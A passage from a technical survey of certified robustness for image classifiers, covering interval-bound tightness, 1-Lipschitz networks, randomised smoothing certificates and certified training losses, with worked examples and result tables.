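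The theorem's assumptions are strong. Every entry of the exact matrix $|W^{(L)} \cdots W^{(1)}|$ must be the same multiple $\tau$ of the corresponding IBP entry, and input coordinates must not exceed 1 in absolute value. When the weights change, the exact entries must also change much less, in relative terms, than the IBP entries. If each row of the exact matrix sums to at most 1, it is enough that they change at most a fifth as much. The result depends mainly on this last assumption. Tightness is the ratio of the exact entries to the IBP entries, so it must rise if training shrinks the IBP entries and the exact ones hardly change. The theorem covers only the part of the loss due to the intervals, so the ordinary loss may still reduce tightness, and the theorem does not guarantee that $\tau$ gets close to 1. Mao and colleagues have since formalised all their proofs in Lean, a computer proof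 system. This removes doubt about the derivation, but trained networks may still not meet the assumptions.

In *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved that IBP training with gradient descent drives the robust training error of a randomly initialised two-layer ReLU network to zero with high probability, provided the perturbation radius is small enough and the network is wide enough. The proof doesn't concern the tightness of the bounds.

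A further theorem about linear networks suggests that width also matters after training. If data with $d$ coordinates lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace, a linear layer of width $k$ can compress them and a second layer can restore them exactly. But for a randomly oriented subspace and large $d$, IBP through these layers multiplies a box's radius by about $2k/\pi$ on average, and even the optimal box grows by about $\sqrt{2k/\pi}$. For $k = 100$, the factors are roughly 64 and 8. With $k = d$, both layers can be the identity, and the box does not grow.

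### Tightness and accuracy in trained networks

The evidence that IBP training makes ReLU networks tight is experimental. Mao and colleagues trained a three-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with radii from 0.00001 to 0.05. Under IBP training, local tightness increased with the radius and reached 0.98, which is close to propagation invariance. Adversarial training with PGD barely changed local tightness.

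They then compared five methods on the same four-layer architecture. COLT is a certified training method that uses no interval bounds. IBP-R adds interval bounds to adversarial training as a weak penalty. SABR applies IBP to a smaller box inside the perturbation set, so its loss is no longer a sound upper bound. The accuracy and certified accuracy figures for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications.

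| Method | Tightness, 2/255 | Accuracy | Certified | Tightness, 8/255 | Accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | – | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

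At both radii, clean accuracy falls as tightness rises. This would be expected if tight interval bounds require restrictive weights, although the methods also differ in other ways. Certified accuracy has no such consistent relationship with tightness. At $2/255$, IBP-R has the highest certified accuracy with a tightness of only 0.033, while at $8/255$, the two methods with a tightness of at least 0.95 have the highest. Networks could be certified without exact interval bounds because these experiments used a complete branch-and-bound verifier, with a limit of 200 seconds.

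SABR can vary the strength of the effect within one method. It propagates a box of radius $\lambda\epsilon$, where $\lambda = 1$ gives IBP and $\lambda = 0$ gives PGD. On CIFAR-10 at $2/255$, lowering $\lambda$ sharply reduced tightness and raised both clean and certified accuracy, until tightness fell below 0.5 at $\lambda = 0.4$. When Mao and colleagues also varied $\epsilon$, tightness depended mainly on the propagated radius $\lambda\epsilon$ and much less on the target radius $\epsilon$.

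A network may have high tightness because its remaining paths agree in sign or because training removed the conflicting ones, and we can't tell which from the tightness alone. Lyu and colleagues observed that most neurons become dead during IBP training, meaning they output zero, and warn that this could limit what the network can represent. In the running example, too, closing the gap with non-negative weights requires removing a path.

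After training, the effects of depth and width partly match the linear theory. When Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP at $2/255$, the share of training images that IBP certified peaked at 7 layers. Tightness fell up to that depth and then rose, which they interpret as stronger regularisation. Widening a seven-layer network from half to 16 times its usual width kept raising the certified share, with diminishing returns, while tightness slowly declined. They state that greater width improved certified accuracy on test images in every setting, but in one of the eleven settings in their table, IBP on CIFAR-10 at $8/255$, it fell from 34.17% to 33.98%. Most of the gains were below one percentage point. The largest was for a fully connected MNIST network with six hidden layers, tested at $\epsilon = 0.1$, where going from 100 to 400 units per layer raised certified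 accuracy from 67.71% to 79.89% and reduced tightness from 0.871 to 0.803.

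## Lipschitz bounds and randomised smoothing

Convex relaxations and interval bounds track a perturbation through the network one layer at a time. A Lipschitz bound is a single number that limits how much the whole network can magnify a change in its input. Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs on noisy copies of the input. Lipschitz bounds and randomised smoothing both certify a radius equal to a score divided by the fastest rate at which that score can fall.

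### Margin divided by magnification

Let $K$ be a number such that $|m_j(x') - m_j(x)| \le K\|x' - x\|$ for all pairs of inputs. Every input in the perturbation set then has a margin of at least $m_j(x) - K\epsilon$. This is positive for every radius below

$$\frac{m_j(x)}{K},$$

and the smallest such radius over the rival classes certifies the prediction. Nobody can improve on this using only $m_j(x)$ and $K$, because the function $m_j(x) - K\|x' - x\|$ has the same value at $x$ and the same constant, and it falls to zero exactly at that radius.

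Often the known Lipschitz constant, $L$, is for the whole vector of scores rather than for one margin. The margin is the inner product of the score vector with a vector that has one entry of 1, one of −1 and zeros elsewhere. For the norm $\ell_p$, Brau and colleagues give the resulting radius as the margin divided by $2^{1/q}L$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. For Euclidean distance the divisor is $\sqrt2\,L$.

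The simplest way to find a Lipschitz constant for a network is to multiply the constants of its layers. A matrix magnifies Euclidean length by at most its largest singular value, and ReLU never magnifies a difference. In the running example, the first layer maps $x$ to $(x, -x)$, which multiplies lengths by $\sqrt2$. The last layer subtracts the sum of the two activations, and its constant is also $\sqrt2$. The product is 2, but the margin is $1.5 - |x|$, whose true constant is 1. At radius 1, the product gives a lower bound of $1.5 - 2 = -0.5$ on the worst-case margin, while the true constant gives 0.5, which is exact. The certified radius is 0.75 with the product and 1.5 with the true constant.

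The loss comes from two factors of $\sqrt2$. First, one unit is always inactive, so ReLU shrinks the change by a factor of $\sqrt2$, which the product does not include. Second, the last layer would magnify the change by $\sqrt2$ only if both activations rose together, and here only one of them changes. In a deep network, such factors multiply. Li and colleagues rank general Lipschitz bounds as looser than interval bounds on ordinary networks, but note that Lipschitz bounds can be tight on networks with specially regularised layers.

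A global Lipschitz constant also has to bound the network's slope everywhere in the input space, even far from the data. But it only has to be computed once, and each certificate then takes a single forward pass.

### Networks with a constant of 1

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the network, and the margin gives the certified radius almost directly. But the bound is only useful if the layers also shrink vectors very little. Orthogonal matrices don't shrink them at all, because they preserve Euclidean length. The matrix $H$ from the discussion of interval bounds is orthogonal, so the product of the layers' Euclidean Lipschitz constants stays at exactly 1 for any number of such layers, while the interval radius keeps growing. An orthogonal matrix maps a ball onto a ball of the same size, but it can turn a box so that a larger axis-aligned box is needed to contain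 it.

The activation function also affects how tight the bound is. Rescaling both layers of the example to a constant of 1 gives the margin $1.5 - |x|/2$, whose slope is only half as large as the bound. Replacing the two ReLU units with a single absolute value gives $1.5 - |x|$ with both weights of size 1, which makes the bound exact. Brau and colleagues describe the ideal case, a smooth two-class score whose gradient has length 1 around the decision boundary. Near the boundary, this score equals the signed distance to it, so the certificate equals the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

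After an ordinary gradient step, an orthogonal matrix is no longer orthogonal. Earlier designs computed the matrix from unconstrained parameters at every step, for example with a matrix exponential or a matrix inverse, which made large networks slow to train. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates the matrix directly, multiplying it by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix. This exponential is orthogonal, so the product is too. Because the steps are small, a few terms of the exponential's power series are accurate enough, and once per epoch the method resets the matrix to the nearest orthogonal one. The activation function takes the absolute value of some coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged.

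LipNeXt combines information from neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels by one position instead of using convolutions. To justify this, Hu and colleagues state a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so that it only shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. The theorem holds for kernels that are small relative to the image. A convolution preserves distances only if its kernel is orthogonal to every shifted copy of itself. If a small kernel had more than one nonzero entry, some shift would make only the first and last of them overlap, and their product would not be zero. The theorem as stated fails for kernels as large as the image. For example, on a row of four pixels, the kernel $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ also preserves distances.

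The table compares LipNeXt with the best earlier 1-Lipschitz network that Hu and colleagues list at each Euclidean radius. The CIFAR-10 rows include only networks trained without extra synthetic images. Accuracy on clean images is in brackets.

| Data set | Radius | Earlier network | Certified (clean) | LipNeXt, certified (clean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | BRONet | 70.6% (81.6%) | 73.2% (85.0%) |
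| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | AOL | 49.0% (71.6%) | 45.9% (81.5%) |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | BRONet, extra synthetic data | 40.7% (52.3%) | 41.2% (57.0%) |
| ImageNet | 1 | LiResNet | 14.2% (18.8%) | 22.4% (41.0%) |

LipNeXt certifies 81.7% and 55.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images at the two radii, compared with 78.3% and 54.5% for the best earlier network, when both are trained with extra synthetic images.

LipNeXt's ImageNet model has two billion parameters, against 86 million for BRONet and 51 million for LiResNet, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of design from that of size. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, widening LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, but going from 64 to 128 layers at a width of 2,048 made no difference. Earlier designs had stopped improving at much smaller sizes.

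These radii are Euclidean, so they can't be compared directly with the $\ell_\infty$ radii of earlier sections. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and changing each of them by $r$ moves the image a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{3072}\,r \approx 55r$. A certificate at Euclidean radius 36/255 therefore covers $\ell_\infty$ changes only up to about 0.65/255.

### Smoothing as a relaxation over functions

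Randomised smoothing averages any classifier's predictions over random noise, so the network need not be designed to have a small Lipschitz constant. Given a base classifier $f$ and a noise level $\sigma$, the smoothed classifier maps an input $x$ to the class that $f$ is most likely to return for $x + \eta$, where $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed this as a certified defence, and later work improved their guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the best possible guarantee for Gaussian noise and Euclidean distance.

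Suppose there are two classes, A and B. Let $h(z)$ be 1 where the base classifier returns A and 0 elsewhere, and let $p$ be the probability that it returns A under noise at $x$. An adversary moves the input by $\delta$. Let $\mu$ and $q$ be the densities of noisy copies of $x$ and $x + \delta$, respectively. Then $p = \int h\mu$, and the probability of A at the new input is $\int hq$. The smoothed classifier still returns A if $\int hq > \tfrac{1}{2}$.

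The function $h$ is far too complicated to reason about, so the certificate uses only $p$. It allows every function with values between 0 and 1 that has the same $p$:

$$\min_{0 \le h \le 1} \int h\,q \quad \text{subject to} \quad \int h\,\mu = p.$$

The actual base classifier is one of these functions, so the minimum cannot exceed its probability of A at $x + \delta$. The objective and the constraint are linear in $h$, so the minimisation is a linear program with infinitely many variables, one for each point of the input space, and a single equality constraint.

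One constraint means one multiplier. For any $\lambda \ge 0$ and any allowed $h$,

$$\int h\,q \;=\; \lambda p - \int h\,(\lambda\mu - q) \;\ge\; \lambda p - \int (\lambda\mu - q)_+,$$

where $(t)_+ = \max(0, t)$. The inequality holds because $h$ is at most 1 where $\lambda\mu - q$ is positive and at least 0 where it is negative. Maximising the right-hand side over $\lambda$ gives the best bound. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, derive smoothing certificates in this way. They prove that the best $\lambda$ gives the exact minimum whenever a single perturbation in the set is the worst one for every $\lambda$.

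For Gaussian noise, the solution has a closed form. The inequality becomes an equality if $h$ is 1 where $q < \lambda\mu$ and 0 where $q > \lambda\mu$. The ratio of the two densities is

$$\frac{q(z)}{\mu(z)} = \exp\!\Big(\frac{\delta\cdot(z - x) - \|\delta\|^2/2}{\sigma^2}\Big),$$

which depends on $z$ only through its position along $\delta$. The worst $h$ is therefore 1 on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$ and 0 on the other. Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. To have probability $p$ under $\mu$, the boundary must lie at distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$. The shift moves the centre of the noise a distance $\|\delta\|$ towards it, so the minimum is

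$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\Big).$$

This exceeds ½ exactly when $\|\delta\| < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which is the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues derived this radius with an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result that the best test for telling two distributions apart is a threshold on the ratio of their densities. They also note that no larger radius can be certified without more information about the base classifier, because the classifier with the flat boundary has the same $p$ and its smoothed prediction changes just beyond this radius.

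### The example under noise

At input 0, the running example's base classifier returns A whenever the noise lies between −1.5 and 1.5. With $\sigma = 1$, this gives $p = 2\Phi(1.5) - 1 \approx 0.866$ and a certified radius of $\Phi^{-1}(0.866) \approx 1.11$.

For a shift of 1, the best multiplier is about 1.84. It gives a lower bound of 0.544 on the probability of A, whose true value is 0.685, so the smoothed classifier provably still returns A. With $\lambda = 1$, the integral in the dual is the total variation distance between the two noise distributions, and the bound is 0.483, which is valid but too low to certify the same shift.

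The smoothed classifier's answer does not change until $x \approx 1.50$, so the certificate misses about a quarter of the true radius. Noise leads to answer B with probability 0.134, half of it to the left of −1.5 and half to the right of 1.5. The certificate must allow for the possibility that all of this probability lies on the side the adversary moves towards. But here a shift to the right makes errors on the right more likely and errors on the left less likely. If the base classifier's only boundary were at 1.5, $p$ would be $\Phi(1.5) \approx 0.933$ and the certified radius exactly 1.5. Cohen and colleagues prove that the certificate is exact for every linear base classifier, and that smoothing does not change such a classifier's answers.

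### The same radius from a Lipschitz constant

The radius also follows from a Lipschitz bound. Define the score $s(x) = \Phi^{-1}(p(x))$, where $p(x)$ is now the probability of A at input $x$. The score is positive where the smoothed classifier returns A. Salman et al. and Levine et al. showed in 2019 that its Lipschitz constant is at most $1/\sigma$. Dividing the score by this bound gives the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ again.

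To see why the constant is $1/\sigma$, differentiate the Gaussian density under the integral. The gradient of $p$ is the average of $h(x + \eta)\,\eta$, divided by $\sigma^2$. In a unit direction $u$, the fastest possible change for a given $p$ comes from putting all the probability of A where $u \cdot \eta$ is largest, which is again the region behind a flat boundary. The average over that region gives

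$$|u \cdot \nabla p(x)| \;\le\; \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))}{\sigma},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The derivative of $\Phi^{-1}$ at $p$ is $1/\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, so in the gradient of $s$ the two density factors cancel and leave $1/\sigma$.

With more than two classes, each class has such a score, and the lead of the top class over the runner-up can shrink at a rate of at most $2/\sigma$. This gives the general formula of Cohen and colleagues, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the top two classes:

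$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

In the example, $s$ is 1.11 at input 0 and reaches zero at 1.50. Its average slope between these inputs is about 0.74, while the certificate uses the maximum slope of 1 throughout. By symmetry, the slope at input 0 is zero.

A 1-Lipschitz network and a smoothed classifier thus use the same certificate but obtain the Lipschitz constant in different ways. The network gets it from constraints on every layer, which limit the functions it can compute. Smoothing gets it from the noise, so the base classifier can be any function.

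### Other noise and other distances

The dual formula also applies to non-Gaussian noise, because only the integral depends on the two densities. For Laplace noise of scale $b$ and $\ell_1$ perturbations, it gives a radius of $-b\log(2(1-p))$, which Zhang and colleagues recover as a special case. In the running example with $b = 1$, the radius is about 0.81.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the dual as a trade-off. The term $\lambda p$ is large when the base classifier is accurate under noise, and the integral is small when the noise at $x$ and the noise at $x + \delta$ overlap. Gaussian noise balances the two poorly in high dimension because nearly all noise vectors have length close to $\sigma\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so at $\sigma = 0.25$ the typical noise vector has length 97. They designed noise with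 more of its mass near the centre. With the same pretrained networks, this raised certified accuracy at Euclidean radius 0.5 from 43% to 46% on CIFAR-10 and from 49% to 50% on ImageNet.

Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) replaced the exact comparison of the two densities with a limit on how far apart the distributions are. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, restate the method. For a convex function $g$ with $g(1) = 0$, the divergence of a distribution $\nu'$ from a distribution $\nu$ is

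$$D_g(\nu' \,\|\, \nu) = \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[g(d\nu'/d\nu)\big].$$

The certificate covers every noise distribution within a stated divergence of the original. The worst case is the solution to a small convex problem with three unknowns: the new probabilities of the top class, the runner-up and all other classes combined.

For example, $g(t) = t\log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is $\|\delta\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$ for two Gaussians. With two classes, the certified radius is then $\sigma\sqrt{-\log(4p(1-p))}$. In the example this is 0.88, compared with 1.11 from the exact dual. The bound is looser because many distributions other than shifted Gaussians satisfy the limit. According to Rose and Oprea, the family of hockey-stick divergences characterises the tight certificates. Its members measure $\int (q - \lambda\mu)_+$, which differs from the integral in the dual only by the constant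 $\lambda - 1$.

Looser divergences are useful when the noise has many parts. Rose and Oprea certify against attackers who alter training examples as well as the test input, so their noise covers random subsets of the data, features and labels. Computing the exact density ratio would be very hard, but divergence bounds for the separate parts combine by simple rules. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) also splits its general guarantee into parts that can be replaced separately, namely a distance between noise distributions and a function of $p$ that gives the distance within which the prediction is guaranteed not to change.

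### Estimating the probability

All of this assumes that $p$ is known, but nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then on 100,000 fresh copies to count how often it predicts that class. From the count they compute a lower confidence limit $\underline p$ that is valid with probability 99.9%. If $\underline p$ exceeds ½, the procedure returns the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline p)$, and otherwise it abstains.

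Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all $n$ copies get the same answer, the confidence limit is only $0.001^{1/n}$. For 100,000 copies this caps the radius at about $3.8\sigma$, and raising the cap to $5\sigma$ would take about 24 million copies. The table shows the effect at input 0 in the running example, using typical values for the sampled radii.

| $\sigma$ | $p$ | Certified radius, exact $p$ | Certified radius, 100,000 samples | True radius of the smoothed classifier |
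|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | above 0.99999 | 1.47 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 1.39 | 1.36 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.866 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.547 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.93 |

If $p$ were known exactly, the smallest noise level would be the best here. With sampling, a middle value wins.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of 500 ImageNet images at Euclidean radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3, using the best of three noise levels for each radius. Accuracy without perturbation for the same models was 67%, 57% and 44%. Smoothing was then the only certified defence shown to work on full-resolution ImageNet. Seven years later, its 37% at radius 1 is still well above LipNeXt's 22.4%, although the sets of test images differ.

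However, smoothing gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so on average up to ten in 10,000 could be false. Hu and colleagues argue that this makes smoothing unsuitable where a guarantee must be absolute. Reducing the risk requires more samples, and certifying a single ImageNet image already took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds.

Ordinary prediction is random too, because a deployed system takes a vote among a limited number of noisy copies of the input and abstains if the vote is close. The certificate, however, applies to the ideal smoothed classifier. On ImageNet, the system abstained on 12% of predictions with 100 copies per image and on 1% with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues warn that an adversary can cause abstentions by moving an input almost to the edge of its certified radius, where the top class has barely more than half the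 votes.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce the computation by changing the guarantee. They use a fast substitute test, such as a threshold on the network's confidence, and calibrate it on a small set of unlabelled inputs. This guarantees that, on average, at most a chosen share of future inputs will pass the test even though an attack has changed their prediction. With a permitted share of 5% on ImageNet, at Euclidean radius 0.14, certification took one forward pass per image instead of 1,950, but the share of images with a certificate fell from 70.1% to 56.1%. They call the guarantee marginal because it holds only on average. It does not establish that any particular input is robust, so it is not a sound certificate in the usual sense.

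### High dimension and the $\ell_\infty$ norm

Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction, so its certificates depend only on the Euclidean length of a perturbation. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions, the worst perturbation changes every coordinate by $r$ and has length $\sqrt d\,r$. Zhang and colleagues prove that the smoothing bound for this ball is the same as for the Euclidean ball of radius $\sqrt d\,r$ that contains it, even though the Euclidean ball has a far larger volume. On ImageNet, $\sqrt d$ is about 388, so certifying $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8/255 would require a Euclidean radius of 12.2, while the largest radius in the results of Cohen and colleagues is 3.

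On CIFAR-10 the factor is only 55, and smoothing remains competitive. With noise designed for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, Zhang and colleagues raised certified accuracy from 25% to 32% at 8/255 and from 58% to 60% at 2/255. Gowal and colleagues had reached about 32% and 50% at the same radii with interval-trained networks, which were smaller but had deterministic certificates. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues obtained only trivial $\ell_\infty$ results with both Gaussian noise and the new noise. They connect this with work by Blum and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues on the limits of smoothing in high dimension.

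Higher resolution alone need not shrink the certified $\ell_\infty$ radius. Cohen and colleagues observe that it takes more noise to hide the content of a larger picture. Averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels turns a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into one of 56 × 56 and divides the standard deviation of independent noise by four. A classifier that works on the small picture at some noise level therefore works on the large one, after averaging, at four times that level, and its certified Euclidean radius is four times as large. The factor $\sqrt d$ is also four times as large, so the $\ell_\infty$ radius stays the same. The problem with high dimension is most severe when the class depends on fine detail that averaging would remove.

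### One noise level for all inputs

A small $\sigma$ cannot certify large radii because of the sampling cap, and a large $\sigma$ makes the base classifier less accurate. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) shows that the noise level with the largest certified radius differs widely from one CIFAR-10 image to the next. The usual proof fails if we choose the best level separately for each input, because the adversary's input might receive a different noise level, and its prediction would then come from a different smoothed classifier.

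Several earlier attempts ran into this problem. Two groups divided the input space into regions, each with a fixed noise level, and stored the regions during testing, so each prediction depended on earlier inputs. Súkeník and colleagues showed in 2022 that proofs based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma allow the noise level to vary only slightly.

Sun and colleagues solve this by also certifying the choice of noise level. Suppose the level is constant within a radius $R_\sigma$ of $x$, and smoothing at that level certifies a radius $R_c$. Then the prediction is constant within the smaller of the two radii. They prove this with the Lipschitz argument, but it also follows directly from the ordinary theorem, since every input within both radii receives the same noise level as $x$ and therefore the same prediction.

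To make the choice certifiable, they train a second network to pick a noise level from a short list and smooth that network too. Each of the two certificates may fail with probability $\alpha/2$, so the probability that either fails is at most $\alpha$. At Euclidean radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% higher in relative terms than with earlier methods that adapt the noise to the input. Inference takes about 60% more computation than standard smoothing. The trade-off remains for each input, and instability in the choice of noise level can now also limit the radius.

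### Does smoothing belong to the common core?

Smoothing certificates closely fit the shared form. The probability of A is a linear function of the noise distribution. An adversary can produce a set $S$ of distributions, with one shifted Gaussian for each allowed perturbation. A limit on a divergence defines a larger, convex set $T$ containing $S$, and the smallest probability of A over $T$ is a safe lower bound. Rose and Oprea describe the method of Dvijotham and colleagues as a convex outer approximation of the perturbation set. The exact Gaussian certificate instead enlarges the set of base classifiers, and its dual works like the single multiplier of the triangle in the running example.

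One objection is that the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier rather than the base classifier. At $\sigma = 3$, the probability of A at input 0 is only 0.38, so the smoothed classifier returns B where the base classifier correctly returns A. The base classifier can also lack robustness within the certified radius. Suppose it also returned B on an interval of width 0.001 around $x = 0.1$. With $\sigma = 1$, $p$ would fall by about 0.0004 and the certified radius would hardly change, yet the base classifier would have an adversarial example at distance 0.1. A convex relaxation, by contrast, gives a bound for the original network itself. This is why Li and colleagues list smoothing as verification for smoothed networks only. The certificate still bounds a worst case for the smoothed classifier, which is the one actually deployed.

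A deeper difference is that smoothing treats the network as a black box. In a convex relaxation, each layer can loosen the bound, and the weights affect the gap through the unstable units and the conflicting paths. For a given $p$, the smoothing bound is the same for a network with ten layers or a hundred, and even for a remote system that returns only class labels. The remaining gap depends on where the noisy copies are misclassified, as the two-sided errors in the example show. The relaxed problem in smoothing has a closed-form solution, so the computation goes into estimating an average instead of bounding a worst case.

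For the same reason, the connection between verifier and training is looser here. Training against a relaxation has to include the bound, or something that controls it, in the loss, because a network trained in the ordinary way gets almost no certificates. Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, obtained their ImageNet certificates by training the base classifier on noisy images with the ordinary loss.

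## Training losses built from certificates

The most direct way to train for certificates is to minimise the certified loss itself. As a function of the margins, cross-entropy is

$$\ell(m) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-m_j}\Big).$$

Each training step computes a lower bound $\underline m_j$ for every rival class, inserts these bounds to get the certified loss $\ell(\underline m)$, and differentiates it with respect to the weights. By the chain rule,

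$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\underline m) = -\sum_{j \ne y} q_j\, \nabla_\theta\, \underline m_j, \qquad q_j = \frac{e^{-\underline m_j}}{1 + \sum_{k \ne y} e^{-\underline m_k}}.$$

The number $q_j$ is the probability that the network would give rival class $j$ if every margin were at its lower bound. The update therefore depends mostly on the rivals with the lowest bounds. Standard software computes the gradients of the bounds.

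### One step on the running example

At input 0 and radius 1, the example's IBP bound is $1.5 - w_1 - w_2$. With both weights equal to 1, the bound is −0.5 and $q$ is 0.62, so the certified loss has a slope of 0.62 in each weight. A gradient descent step on the loss with a learning rate of 0.48 then lowers each weight by 0.3, the same change as a gradient ascent step on the bound with a learning rate of 0.3.

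| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (0.7, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP bound at input 0 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Exact worst-case margin at input 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Certified loss | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Robust loss | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Largest margin for A over the interval from 2 to 4 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

IBP can now certify input 0, which was already robust before the step. The last row shows that the step also makes another input, $x = 3$ with class B, lose its robustness. That input is robust only while the margin for A at $x = 2$, which is $1.5 - 2w_1$, is negative, and the step raises this margin from −0.5 to 0.1. The network still classifies 3 correctly, but an adversary can now change the answer by moving the input to 2.

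A real training step averages over many examples. If the batch contains −3 and 3 (class B) as well as 0 (class A), the class-B inputs contribute a slope of −0.76 in each weight. This outweighs the 0.62 from input 0, so the weights rise slightly. The total certified loss is lowest when both weights are about 1.10. All three inputs are then robust, but IBP certifies only the two class-B inputs, because its bound on the margin at input 0 is −0.69, while the exact margin is 0.40.

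Li and colleagues describe a group of methods that penalise a quantity the verifier depends on, rather than including the bound itself in the loss. For example, Xiao and colleagues showed that the number of unstable units limits the number of cases a branch-and-bound verifier has to examine, and they penalised instability during training. For Lipschitz certificates, the natural penalty is on the Lipschitz constant. Adding such a penalty to the ordinary loss makes certificates easier to obtain, but the sum is generally not an upper bound on the robust loss.

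### CROWN-IBP

CROWN makes a separate backward pass to find the limits of each hidden layer, which takes too long for training. CROWN-IBP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, takes all the hidden limits from one forward IBP pass and makes a backward pass only for the margins. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, give its loss as

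$$(1-\kappa)\,\ell(m(x)) + \kappa\,\ell\big((1-\beta)\,\underline m^{\text{IBP}} + \beta\,\underline m^{\text{CROWN-IBP}}\big).$$

During training, $\kappa$ rises from 0 to 0.5 or 1, which moves weight from the ordinary loss to the certified one. Meanwhile, $\beta$ can fall from 1 to 0, so training starts with the tighter bound and ends with plain IBP.

A weighted average of two lower bounds is itself a lower bound, so the certified term is an upper bound on the robust loss for every $\beta$. The whole expression is guaranteed to be an upper bound only when $\kappa = 1$, because the loss at the unperturbed input can be smaller than the robust loss.

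For non-negative weights in the running example, the CROWN-IBP bound at input 0 is exact, and the mixed bound is

$$1.5 - \max(w_1, w_2) - (1-\beta)\min(w_1, w_2).$$

At $\beta = 1$, the smaller weight has no effect on the loss. As $\beta$ falls, the loss penalizes the smaller weight more, although lowering that weight does not make the input more robust.

Computing a separate backward bound for every rival class becomes slow with 200 classes. In 2020 Xu and colleagues bounded the loss directly, which reduces computation by a factor equal to the number of classes. Shi and colleagues later removed both gradual changes, in $\kappa$ and in $\beta$, with a special initialisation, a regulariser and batch normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's input using its mean and spread over a batch of examples.

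### Combining attacks with bounds

Training on a sound upper bound gives networks that are easy to certify but not very accurate. If a stronger verifier checks the network afterwards, the training loss does not have to be an upper bound, because the soundness of the certificates depends only on the verifier. Several methods therefore use a loss between the adversarial loss $\ell(m(x_{\text{adv}}))$ and the certified loss.

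COLT, by Balunović and Vechev, runs the attack inside the network. Split the network into its first layers $h$ and the remaining layers $g$. A relaxation, in their case DeepZ, gives a convex set $T$ that contains $h(x')$ for every allowed input $x'$. PGD then searches this set instead of the perturbation set:

$$L_{\text{COLT}} = \ell\big(m_g(z_{\text{adv}})\big), \qquad z_{\text{adv}} \in T,$$

where $m_g(z)$ contains the margins that $g$ computes from $z$. The largest loss over $T$ would be an upper bound on the robust loss, but PGD may miss it, so the COLT loss can be too high or too low.

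TAPS also splits the network, but it uses IBP for the first part, so $T$ is a box. It runs a separate attack for each rival class $j$ to find a point $z_j$ in the box, and trains on $\ell(\tilde m)$ with $\tilde m_j = m_{g,j}(z_j)$. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) explains that the overestimate from IBP and the underestimate from PGD partly cancel. De Palma describes TAPS as a refinement of COLT that connects the gradients of the relaxation with those of the attack. The TAPS loss is not guaranteed to be an upper bound either.

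SABR applies IBP to the whole network but only to a small box around an adversarial example. It first finds $x_{\text{adv}}$ with PGD. It then moves this point just far enough towards $x$ for a box of radius $\lambda\epsilon$ around it to fit inside the perturbation set:

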